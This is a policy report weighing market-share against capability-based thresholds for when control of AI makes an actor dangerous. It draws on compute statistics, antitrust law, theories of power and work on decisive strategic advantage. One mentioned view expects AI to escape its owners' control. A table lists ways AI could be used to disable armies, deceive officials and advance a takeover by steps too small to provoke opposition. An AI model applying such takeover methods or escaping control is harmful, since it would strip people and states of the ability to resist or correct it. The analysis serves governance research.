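# Relative share versus absolute capability as the basis for AI danger thresholds

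## What an AI danger threshold is, and two ways to set one

An AI danger threshold is a stated level of control over AI at which an actor (a person, company, government or coalition) counts as a serious threat to other people's freedom or safety. People who fear that AI could put too much power in too few hands disagree about whether to set that level by an actor's share of the world's AI or by what the actor could do with the AI it controls.

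Two hypothetical companies illustrate the disagreement over when a company has crossed a danger threshold. Alder controls 60% of the world's AI at a time when AI is weak. Its systems draft letters, sort photographs and write passable code, but even together they could not defeat a small-town police force. Birch operates some years later and controls only 5% of the world's AI, but by then AI is strong enough that Birch's share could disable a national army by breaking into its communications and shutting down its weapons.

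The answer depends on whether the threshold is based on relative share or absolute capability. Relative share is the fraction of some total, such as the world's AI, that one actor controls. A threshold of 30% or 50% puts Alder over and Birch under. Absolute capability is what an actor could accomplish with its AI against a named opponent, regardless of its share. A threshold of "able to disable a national army" puts Birch over and Alder under. No share threshold can do the same, because Alder's share is larger than Birch's. Lowering the threshold to 5% would include Birch, but it would also include Alder and as many as nineteen other actors in Birch's world, since twenty holdings of 5% make up the whole.

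### What the percentages are percentages of

A relative threshold is set as a share of some total, usually compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers often measure the compute used in training in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic (see the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training produces an AI model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in a very large body of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Whoever holds a finished model can run many copies of it at once, up to the limit of their compute.

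Compute is not the same as capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a developer needs to reach any given level of ability. The same chips therefore do more each year. Alder could stay at a 60% share for a decade and by the end be able to do what Birch can do.

"Controls" is also ambiguous. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates three things that are often conflated: who develops the models, who provides them as a service, and who decides what tasks they perform. Different parties can fill these roles. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put the combined share of the world's AI compute held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds, yet paying customers decide what much of that compute does from day to day. One reader of the essay objected that whoever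 owns the hardware could cut the customers off. The reply was that a host depends on its customers for revenue and has contracts with them, so seizing the machines would be expensive. That seems right in ordinary times but much less certain in a crisis. Alder and Birch control their AI in the strong sense that each decides what its systems do and no customer can overrule it.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and each round may take less time than the one before. This could turn an actor's modest lead over its nearest rival, measured in time or capability, into a very large one, while also increasing the leader's absolute capability.

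Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, imagines such a case in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her story, a company named Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors follow within months. Apex later seeks a merger that would give the combined firm 60% of the compute behind US AI systems. By 2035 the executives of the two firms could seize the country's AI council outright, but they no longer need to. Share and capability rise together in this story, so a threshold based on either would eventually have been crossed. Alder and Birch are useful because they separate the two. Hadshar also allows that there may be no intelligence explosion, or one that fizzles and lets competitors that are behind catch up.

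### What a threshold is for

The mildest use of a threshold is as a warning. The AI developer Anthropic defines a "capability threshold" as a level of model capability, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

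Setting the level in advance matters because it determines how a company responds when a model reaches it. In April 2026 OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 model, found that it met the company's "High" level for cyber capability, and introduced deployment safeguards and a restricted-access programme. That same month Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Mythos Preview's result triggered nothing under Anthropic's safety policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

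Thresholds can also carry legal duties or bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numbers. Developers need a licence or must accept monitoring above a "regulated" threshold, and the activity is illegal above a "strict" one. The strict thresholds for training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Three proposals give both kinds of threshold for training, and each sets the regulated threshold at a hundredth of the strict one.

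All of these lines apply to a model or a training run, whereas a danger threshold in this report applies to an actor. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but how dangerous an actor is depends on how many copies of a model it can run, who could refuse its orders, and what its opponents have. The remedies also differ. An actor over the line might have to disclose what it holds or admit outside auditors, or a government might force it to share access or give up some of its compute.

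Timing is also harder, because an actor strong enough to override a government can ignore its order to stop. The threshold therefore has to be well below the level at which the actor would win, when the actor may have done nothing wrong. If it is too low, it gives officials a reason to act against companies merely for being successful. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A number alone is therefore not enough to justify a threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

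### How this differs from market dominance

Competition law already uses thresholds based on market share. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover abuse of a dominant position, describe dominance as economic strength that lets a firm act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is by itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. Below 40%, the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely, though possible, for instance where customers depend on the firm or rivals cannot expand. Dominance is lawful, but a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition.

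American courts require a larger market share. Hovenkamp (2025), in *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power*, traces the case law to Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1945 that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was not enough. In 2025 the judge in the case against Meta noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power below 75%.

If Alder's 60% of the world's AI were also 60% of a properly defined market, the Commission would have good evidence of dominance, though an American court would probably want more. Neither would take much interest in Birch, the company that can disable an army, because its share is only 5%.

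Lowering the percentage would not fix this, because competition law addresses a different harm. The Commission defines market power as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level, or to keep output, quality, variety or innovation below it. Birch could charge fair prices, treat every customer well and still be able to defeat a state. A military AI programme might sell nothing and so have no market share to measure. Competition law is not entirely separate from political concerns. In its 2022 judgment on Google's Android system, the EU's General Court linked consumers' interest in having more than one source of information online to plurality in a democratic society, but this remark is peripheral to a body of law about markets.

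Hovenkamp also describes a similar dispute in antitrust law. Courts use market share as evidence of whether a firm can raise the market price by cutting its own output. A firm with 90% of the market cannot do this if its rivals can expand instantly and at no cost. Some courts have therefore tried to measure this power directly, from prices, profits and the exclusion of rivals. One let a claim proceed despite the objection that its method would count three firms in a single market as monopolists. Hovenkamp thinks this contradicts the meaning of "monopoly". That is a fair complaint about monopoly, but it doesn't apply to an absolute measure of danger, because three actors can each be able to disable the same army.

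### Power to do things and power over people

If the harm is not high prices, it is some kind of power, and theorists have never agreed on what power is. The sociologist Max Weber's classic definition is the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl put it more simply, writing that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Both definitions describe power over people. Another tradition treats power as the ability to act, or power to do things. Thomas Hobbes defined it as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able".

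The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a dispute about how power over people relates to power to do things. Some theorists hold that power over people is just one of many abilities, the ability to impose one's will. Pitkin and others think the two are different meanings of one word and that merging them is a mistake. The first view is more practical for AI. If a company's AI designs better medicines, the company has gained an ability, but not one that anybody needs to fear. If its AI can shut down an army, it has gained an ability to act against other people. An absolute danger threshold has to pick out abilities of this second kind, so the definition of absolute capability includes a named opponent.

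Weber's phrase "despite resistance" makes an actor's power depend partly on who opposes it. An AI that beats an unprepared army may fail against one with good AI of its own, so even a test of what an actor can do involves a comparison with its opponents. Building on Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in the context of AI as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

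Relative share fits less easily into either tradition. It treats power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to that picture well before anyone applied it to AI. She argued that power is a relation, not a possession, and that domination can persist in societies where power is widely dispersed. A defender of share measures can answer that compute is physical and can be counted. But the count is still a proxy for a relation between people, and how good a proxy it is remains an open question.

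### How far the world is from the extreme

Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. A group that used AI to seize one government would not yet meet this demanding standard, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the most extreme case similarly, with almost all global power in one country, one company or even one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. Stead and Hobbs add the condition that most people lose their power in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Contestability is the ability of other people and institutions to resist, correct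 or remove a powerful actor. The descriptions of the two companies above leave it out, and including it could change how we judge either one.

Today's world is a long way from that. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, about 0.6% of the $110 trillion world economy. Even that overstates its weight, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each business adds. Hadshar still sees this world as unequal, noting that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But these economic shares contrast sharply with the two-thirds of AI compute that three companies hold. Whether that contrast is alarming depends on how much AI compute can do, which a share does not measure.

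### The two intuitions

People who set the threshold by share or lead think danger begins when one actor has so much more AI than anyone else that the rest can no longer balance it. Those who set it by absolute capability think danger begins when an actor can do some particular terrible thing, regardless of how many others can do it too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states a version of the absolute view for models: with some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, further improvement may matter much less than whether the model has crossed the line.

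The same person can find both approaches persuasive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI stopped advancing at its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also said that if AI made everyone far more capable, there might be no concentration to worry about. She expects instead that AI will become able to do most human work and that small groups will get far more of that AI than anyone else.

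## Relative measures: an actor's share and its lead

Having far more AI than anyone else can mean holding most of the AI that exists (a large share) or being well ahead of the nearest rival (a large lead). A lead can be measured by how much better the actor's AI is than the rival's, or by how long the rival needs to reach the same level of capability.

An actor can have a large share without a large lead, or the reverse. Suppose one company holds 10% of the world's compute and ninety others hold 1% each. The first company has ten times as much as any rival but falls below a 30% threshold. If two companies instead hold 49% and 48%, both are far over the threshold and neither has much of a lead. Share and lead can differ even more easily when they measure different things, since a company with a small share of compute may have the best model by several months.

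An actor with more than half of something has more than everyone else combined, so it must be ahead of each of them. A leader with less than half can lose its lead if others form an alliance. If three actors hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the first leads until the other two join forces, which puts it behind even though its own share has not changed.

### A share of what?

A "share of AI" must be a share of some specified total, such as the supply of chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. But these firms sell what they make and have little say over how buyers use it. Shares by value can also mislead, because two equally powerful chips can be counted at very different prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the price of an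 Nvidia chip is what the customer pays, whereas the price of a chip that Google designs for itself is only what Google pays its suppliers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, gets around this by counting computing power. It compares the number of simple calculations each chip can do per second with the number for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

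These figures don't fit the claim, repeated by Stead and Hobbs, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world total, so by Epoch's count the other three had at most about 61%, and less after subtracting Oracle. The estimates are uncertain, though, and the upper end of most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales is about twice the lower end. Shares can be more certain than the amounts behind them, because an error in Nvidia's chip sales affects every owner of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes this point about comparing companies. Even so, a legal threshold of exactly 30% would require more precision than anyone outside these companies now has.

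Counting compute by owner also understates how much some of the most important actors have. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, so they barely appear in a list of owners. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore estimates how much each leading developer uses, whoever owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and models for biology, robotics and other uses.

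OpenAI's share of compute is uncertain partly because the total number of chips running is uncertain. Epoch puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them, compared with 12 million and 14% if it was six months.

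Renting can also move compute from one rival to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with around 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI. Whether those chips count towards xAI's share or Anthropic's depends on whether compute is counted by owner or by user.

A country's share of AI compute can be measured by where the chips are or by who owns them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to the November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's analysis. The report adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power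 is much lower because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and comes from a different dataset, so foreign ownership and rented machines don't explain the whole gap between 5% and 10%. China would exceed a 15% threshold if the regulator counted chips, but not if it counted computing power.

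### Models, users and control

Compute is only an input, so a regulator might prefer to look at who has the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, into a single score. Epoch AI lists thirteen models that set a record among reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. OpenAI therefore set 77% of the records, though it owned hardly any of the world's AI compute and used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. Counting records is a crude measure, since three of the thirteen models beat the previous best by less than a point, but the comparison shows how much a company's share can vary with the total it is measured against.

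AI looks most dispersed when measured by its users. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it. A similar argument is that concentrated development need not mean concentrated control, because developing models, providing them and deciding what they do are separate activities. If a few companies build all the best models but millions of customers choose the tasks and adapt the models to their own purposes, the world's AI does not serve a single plan. On this view, concentrated development or hosting is much less alarming by itself, because the most feared outcome, in which AI systems act together towards one goal and overpower everybody else, requires concentrated control.

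The argument from users is more reassuring the more compute customers direct. At Anthropic they direct a minority of it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to Anthropic's own research and development, and by one estimate less than a third went to serving customers. Spending only approximates computing power, and outside the leading developers a great deal of compute responds to many different customers. But the argument is weakest for the companies that people worry about most. An intelligence explosion would run on research compute, which customers do not direct.

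### How a share can grow

A company can keep buying chips and still lose share, because the total is growing so quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An actor has to increase its purchases at that pace to keep its share of new chips.

The leading developers have been growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. In a hypothetical from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a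 half years, passes 50% after a little more than three, and reaches about 80% within five.

Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and it might fail because once two companies use most of the world's compute, their use can hardly grow faster than chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and quadrupling compute every year from there would mean more than doubling that spending annually. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The early part of the scenario is more believable than the end, and it is enough to cross a 50% line. Everyone else's compute would also grow during those years, but more slowly.

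### Putting a number on a lead

A lead is harder to measure than a share because it requires a scale of capability, such as the Epoch index. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead corresponds to 5/14 of a year, or a little over four months.

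The lead was gone about a week later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and by 17 November it was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The calculation correctly estimated how long a rival would need if it started from 169 and improved at the usual pace, but OpenAI was already further along than its released model. Comparing public models will therefore often exaggerate a lead, and it will hide one when a company doesn't release its best model.

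Converting points to months does work in some cases. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, about five points below the best model of the time. At 14 points a year, that gap again converts to a little over four months. The first model to score higher than Kimi K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March, four months and eleven days before Kimi K3.

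Measurement error is large compared with gaps of this size. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues describe a new method that gives the probability that one model is better than another. It gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is better than the older Fable 5.1. A law that set its threshold by lead would do better to use probabilities like these, because a 72% chance that a model is ahead is a weak reason to impose duties.

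Who is ahead also depends on the skill being measured. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164, but Astra, though well ahead in mathematics, trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In cybersecurity, perhaps the skill most relevant to an attack on a state, the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, level with the top closed models of six or seven months before. The leading companies as a group can therefore be half a year ahead of the models the public can download, while no single company is more than a few weeks ahead of the next.

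A lead on the index does not necessarily mean much ability at any particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the top two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. How much a lead of some months matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

### Why a majority might be enough

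None of this explains why any particular share should be dangerous. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson offers an explanation for a majority share, though of economic output rather than of AI as such. He asks whether the leading country in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

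The first premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work, would let a country turn its output into more workers. A richer country cannot simply manufacture more workers today, but with AGI it could spend its output on AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend. The second premise is that this loop makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger. If this holds for every country, the largest grows fastest and its share rises. The third premise is that the process continues for long enough, which would eventually require output to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology it could double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much, so a reader who agrees with them can reject the second premise.

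His charts use the formula Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², and dividing by Y gives the growth rate, kY. An economy that is twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, whereas under exponential growth the rate is the same at any size.

If two economies have outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 1/6000, the larger initially grows at 1% per unit of time and the smaller at 0.67%.

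| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Its share under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 60% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% |

The smaller economy's output almost triples, so on average its people are better off than before, but its share of world output falls from 40% to 2%. Most of the shift comes late. The larger economy reaches a 67% share after doubling its output and a 98% share after growing a hundredfold. The formula gives it infinite output at time 100, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

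### Trade and the 50% line

Without trade, the largest economy outgrows the others, however small its share. But countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the formula should apply to trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output, more than any other country. If the countries that produce the other 75% trade freely with one another, they form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. An economy with 40% of output that faces two with 30% each leads only until those two combine, after which it is the smaller economy in the table.

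Davidson accepts the objection and raises the requirement to more than 50% of world output. A country with that share could refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them. His argument therefore supports a threshold based on lead if countries don't trade, and one based on share if they do.

He considers it plausible that a country could get there. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This is consistent with an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would make the American share 73%. The share itself could not rise eightfold, because it starts at 25%. China might get there instead if it led in AI, particularly if superintelligence needs a huge industrial build-up.

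If a 50% threshold counted a coalition as one actor, the United States and its allies would have crossed it before AGI existed, because they already produce more than half of the world's output. Hardly anyone would call that a takeover. In this argument, a majority is dangerous only when combined with accelerating growth and a shared decision to leave the others behind.

### Suppliers and copying

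No country makes everything it needs, and chips are the clearest example. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, so if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that the losses from ending trade might be short-lived. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that kept it on course for dominance. When output doubles every year or every week, a brief setback is worth accepting to become dominant.

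This reply assumes that the damage falls evenly. Suppose the leader produces 60 units of output and the others produce 40. If the leader's output drops to a third and theirs only to a half, each side produces 20 and the leader loses its majority. The side with the scarce suppliers could well suffer less. Davidson may be right that the leader can still get through by bargaining, but then it needs more than 50% by a margin that depends on what it imports.

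Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Invention is slow and costly, and copying is easier, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Training techniques from American companies helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek build its R1 model. Davidson thinks similar systems became much easier to build after OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, in a post which included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a rival's model, and they can take apart a chip or a robot. In terms of the formula, copying breaks the link between a country's size and its growth rate. If the smaller economy copies so well that it grows as fast as the larger one, the split stays at 60 to 40 however fast both grow.

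A government could try to stop this, but its own companies would work against it. American AI firms would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there and AI is worth more in combination with them. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. Blocking such sales would raise the United States' future share but make it poorer in the short run, which would be a strange choice for a democracy.

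He sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, then forbid any sale that would help others catch up. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, and he is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

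Copying might be slower than Davidson expects. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster while foreign engineers still needed months to take a product apart, each copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished. If they had AI almost as good as the leader's, copying would speed up too. The strength of the diffusion objection therefore depends on the size of the lead and cannot be judged from a share of output. He also considers whether a winning majority might later split and repeat the process on its own members, but he thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent that.

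A country that temporarily produces most of the world's output could make its majority permanent by claiming resources in space, even if growth ends and other countries catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources, which would make its share permanent but no larger. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

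### Could one company do it?

Davidson applies the same reasoning to a company. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's compute. This would give it close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. That would still not be enough, because producing goods also takes factories, machines and vehicles, and the company would need more than half of those before a competitor caught up. Davidson's 50% line is a share of output, and he does not show that controlling half of the world's AI compute would have the same effect.

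The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Davidson generously assumes the company starts with $1 trillion of its own and has nine months to multiply it. If robots and factories could build copies of themselves fast enough to double the company's capital every month, it would have $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine, passing the rest of the world during the ninth month.

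The outcome is very sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, and at that rate $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. The company would also have to keep its monopoly throughout and fend off a government, which would have strong security reasons to step in because so much industry could be turned to making weapons. For these reasons he calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. A company does have one advantage over a country, since it can block sales that would help others catch up without having to restrain rival firms at home.

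He later revised part of this. He now thinks the relevant starting point is the much stronger AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, and that such AI might make physical capital double quickly enough. He therefore considers the company's success more likely than he first thought, though he gives no new probability.

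## Absolute measures: the power to defeat a state or override its institutions

A company that tried to outgrow the world, as in Davidson's scenario, would have to withstand a government that wanted to stop it. Its chances would depend on what its AI could do against that government's soldiers, police and courts, and an absolute threshold measures that capability.

An actor A crosses an absolute threshold if its chance of achieving a named outcome O, when it tries and a named opponent B resists, is higher than a stated probability p. In symbols, the condition is P(O | A tries, B resists) > p. The formula does not include the actor's share of the world's AI, although that share may affect the chance of success. It also leaves out the actor's intentions. Because it assumes an attempt, a company whose owners would never attack anyone can still cross the threshold.

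Suppose Birch, the hypothetical company with 5% of the world's AI, had the following chances of success against one army, with and without AI defences.

| What Birch tries to do | Army without AI defences | Same army with AI defences |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the army's communications for a day | 95% | 70% |
| Stop the army from fighting for a month | 70% | 25% |
| Force the government to surrender | 30% | 5% |

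Birch crosses the threshold in three of the six cases if p is 50%, in five if p is 20%, and in only one if p is 90%, although Birch is the same throughout. Someone who wants to regulate Birch can pick an easy outcome and a low probability, while Birch's lawyers can pick a hard outcome and a high one. The claim that an actor "could defeat a state" therefore means little unless it specifies which state and with what probability.

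The number of attempts matters too. An actor with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent tries. Intruders on a computer network can often try again after a failure, but the leaders of a failed coup rarely can. It makes more sense to apply p to a whole campaign over a stated period than to a single attempt.

### Three accounts of decisive strategic advantage

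Decisive strategic advantage is the best-known absolute standard and one of the most demanding. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines it as advantages "sufficient to enable" complete world domination, so the opponent is in effect everybody else. He doesn't specify a probability of success. He separately considers whether the leading project would use its advantage to suppress competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

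Domination can be harder than destruction. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require safety from both existing and future attacks. An actor that could destroy a country but would perish in the retaliation lacks a decisive strategic advantage, though most people would still consider it dangerous.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition that requires an actor to be able to secure what it wants "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The paper examines whether the United States could reassure its rivals while developing very powerful AI, so the opponents it considers are states, some with nuclear weapons. An attacker must therefore be able to win and also reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept.

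This standard is hard to meet. If a rival has 100 nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The attacker would almost certainly win the war but would probably still suffer a nuclear strike. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, and Coates, whose definition they borrow, considers it unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI.

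The paper uses the word "trampling" for using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. It also suggests that rivals might expect an American advantage to be temporary, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the advantage to last indefinitely. For the country under threat, trampling is a more useful concept than permanent advantage, because an advantage that lasted two years could be long enough to end that country's independence before the attacker declined.

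Rivals may also act before anyone crosses a threshold. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. A rival that gave each a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would put the overall danger at 12.5%. Some governments might start a war over a 12.5% chance of destruction. Patell and Guest are more hopeful, arguing that a doubtful rival needs less reassurance than one that is certain.

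*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every opponent's defences quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge. An actor that could conquer the world only by losing half its population would not meet this definition.

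The other two camps reject the dominance doctrine for different reasons. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" agree that AI will become that powerful but expect its owners to lose control of it. Any measure of an actor's absolute capability has to assume that the actor's AI obeys it, so such measures stop being meaningful if the extinction doctrine is right.

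### The abilities that matter

Amadori and colleagues list military abilities that could produce a decisive advantage, drawing on work by RAND, a research organisation, and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives Bostrom's more general list of six "superpowers", including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. The two lists overlap, and most of the abilities could be used against institutions as well as armies.

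| Ability | Possible use against armed forces | Possible use against institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Disable communications, weapons or the means of retaliation | Steal officials' secrets or corrupt the records they rely on |
| Weapons development | Create new weapons, or missile defences that make retaliation fail | Threaten a government until it gives way |
| Automated forces | Fight without soldiers who might refuse orders | Enforce orders without the cooperation of police |
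| Strategy | Plan a campaign and anticipate the response | Advance in steps too small to provoke opposition |
| Persuasion and deception | Convince commanders to stand down, or make battlefield information unreliable | Mislead voters, officials and journalists |
| Economic production | Build weapons faster than the state can | Make the government dependent on the actor's money |
| AI research | Improve all of the abilities above | Improve all of the abilities above |

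These lists assume that greater intelligence brings greater power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans enormously more powerful. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them, and a supercomputer's relation to humans might be similar. This is a good reason to base an absolute threshold on particular outcomes rather than on a general measure of ability such as the Epoch index.

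### Defeating an army

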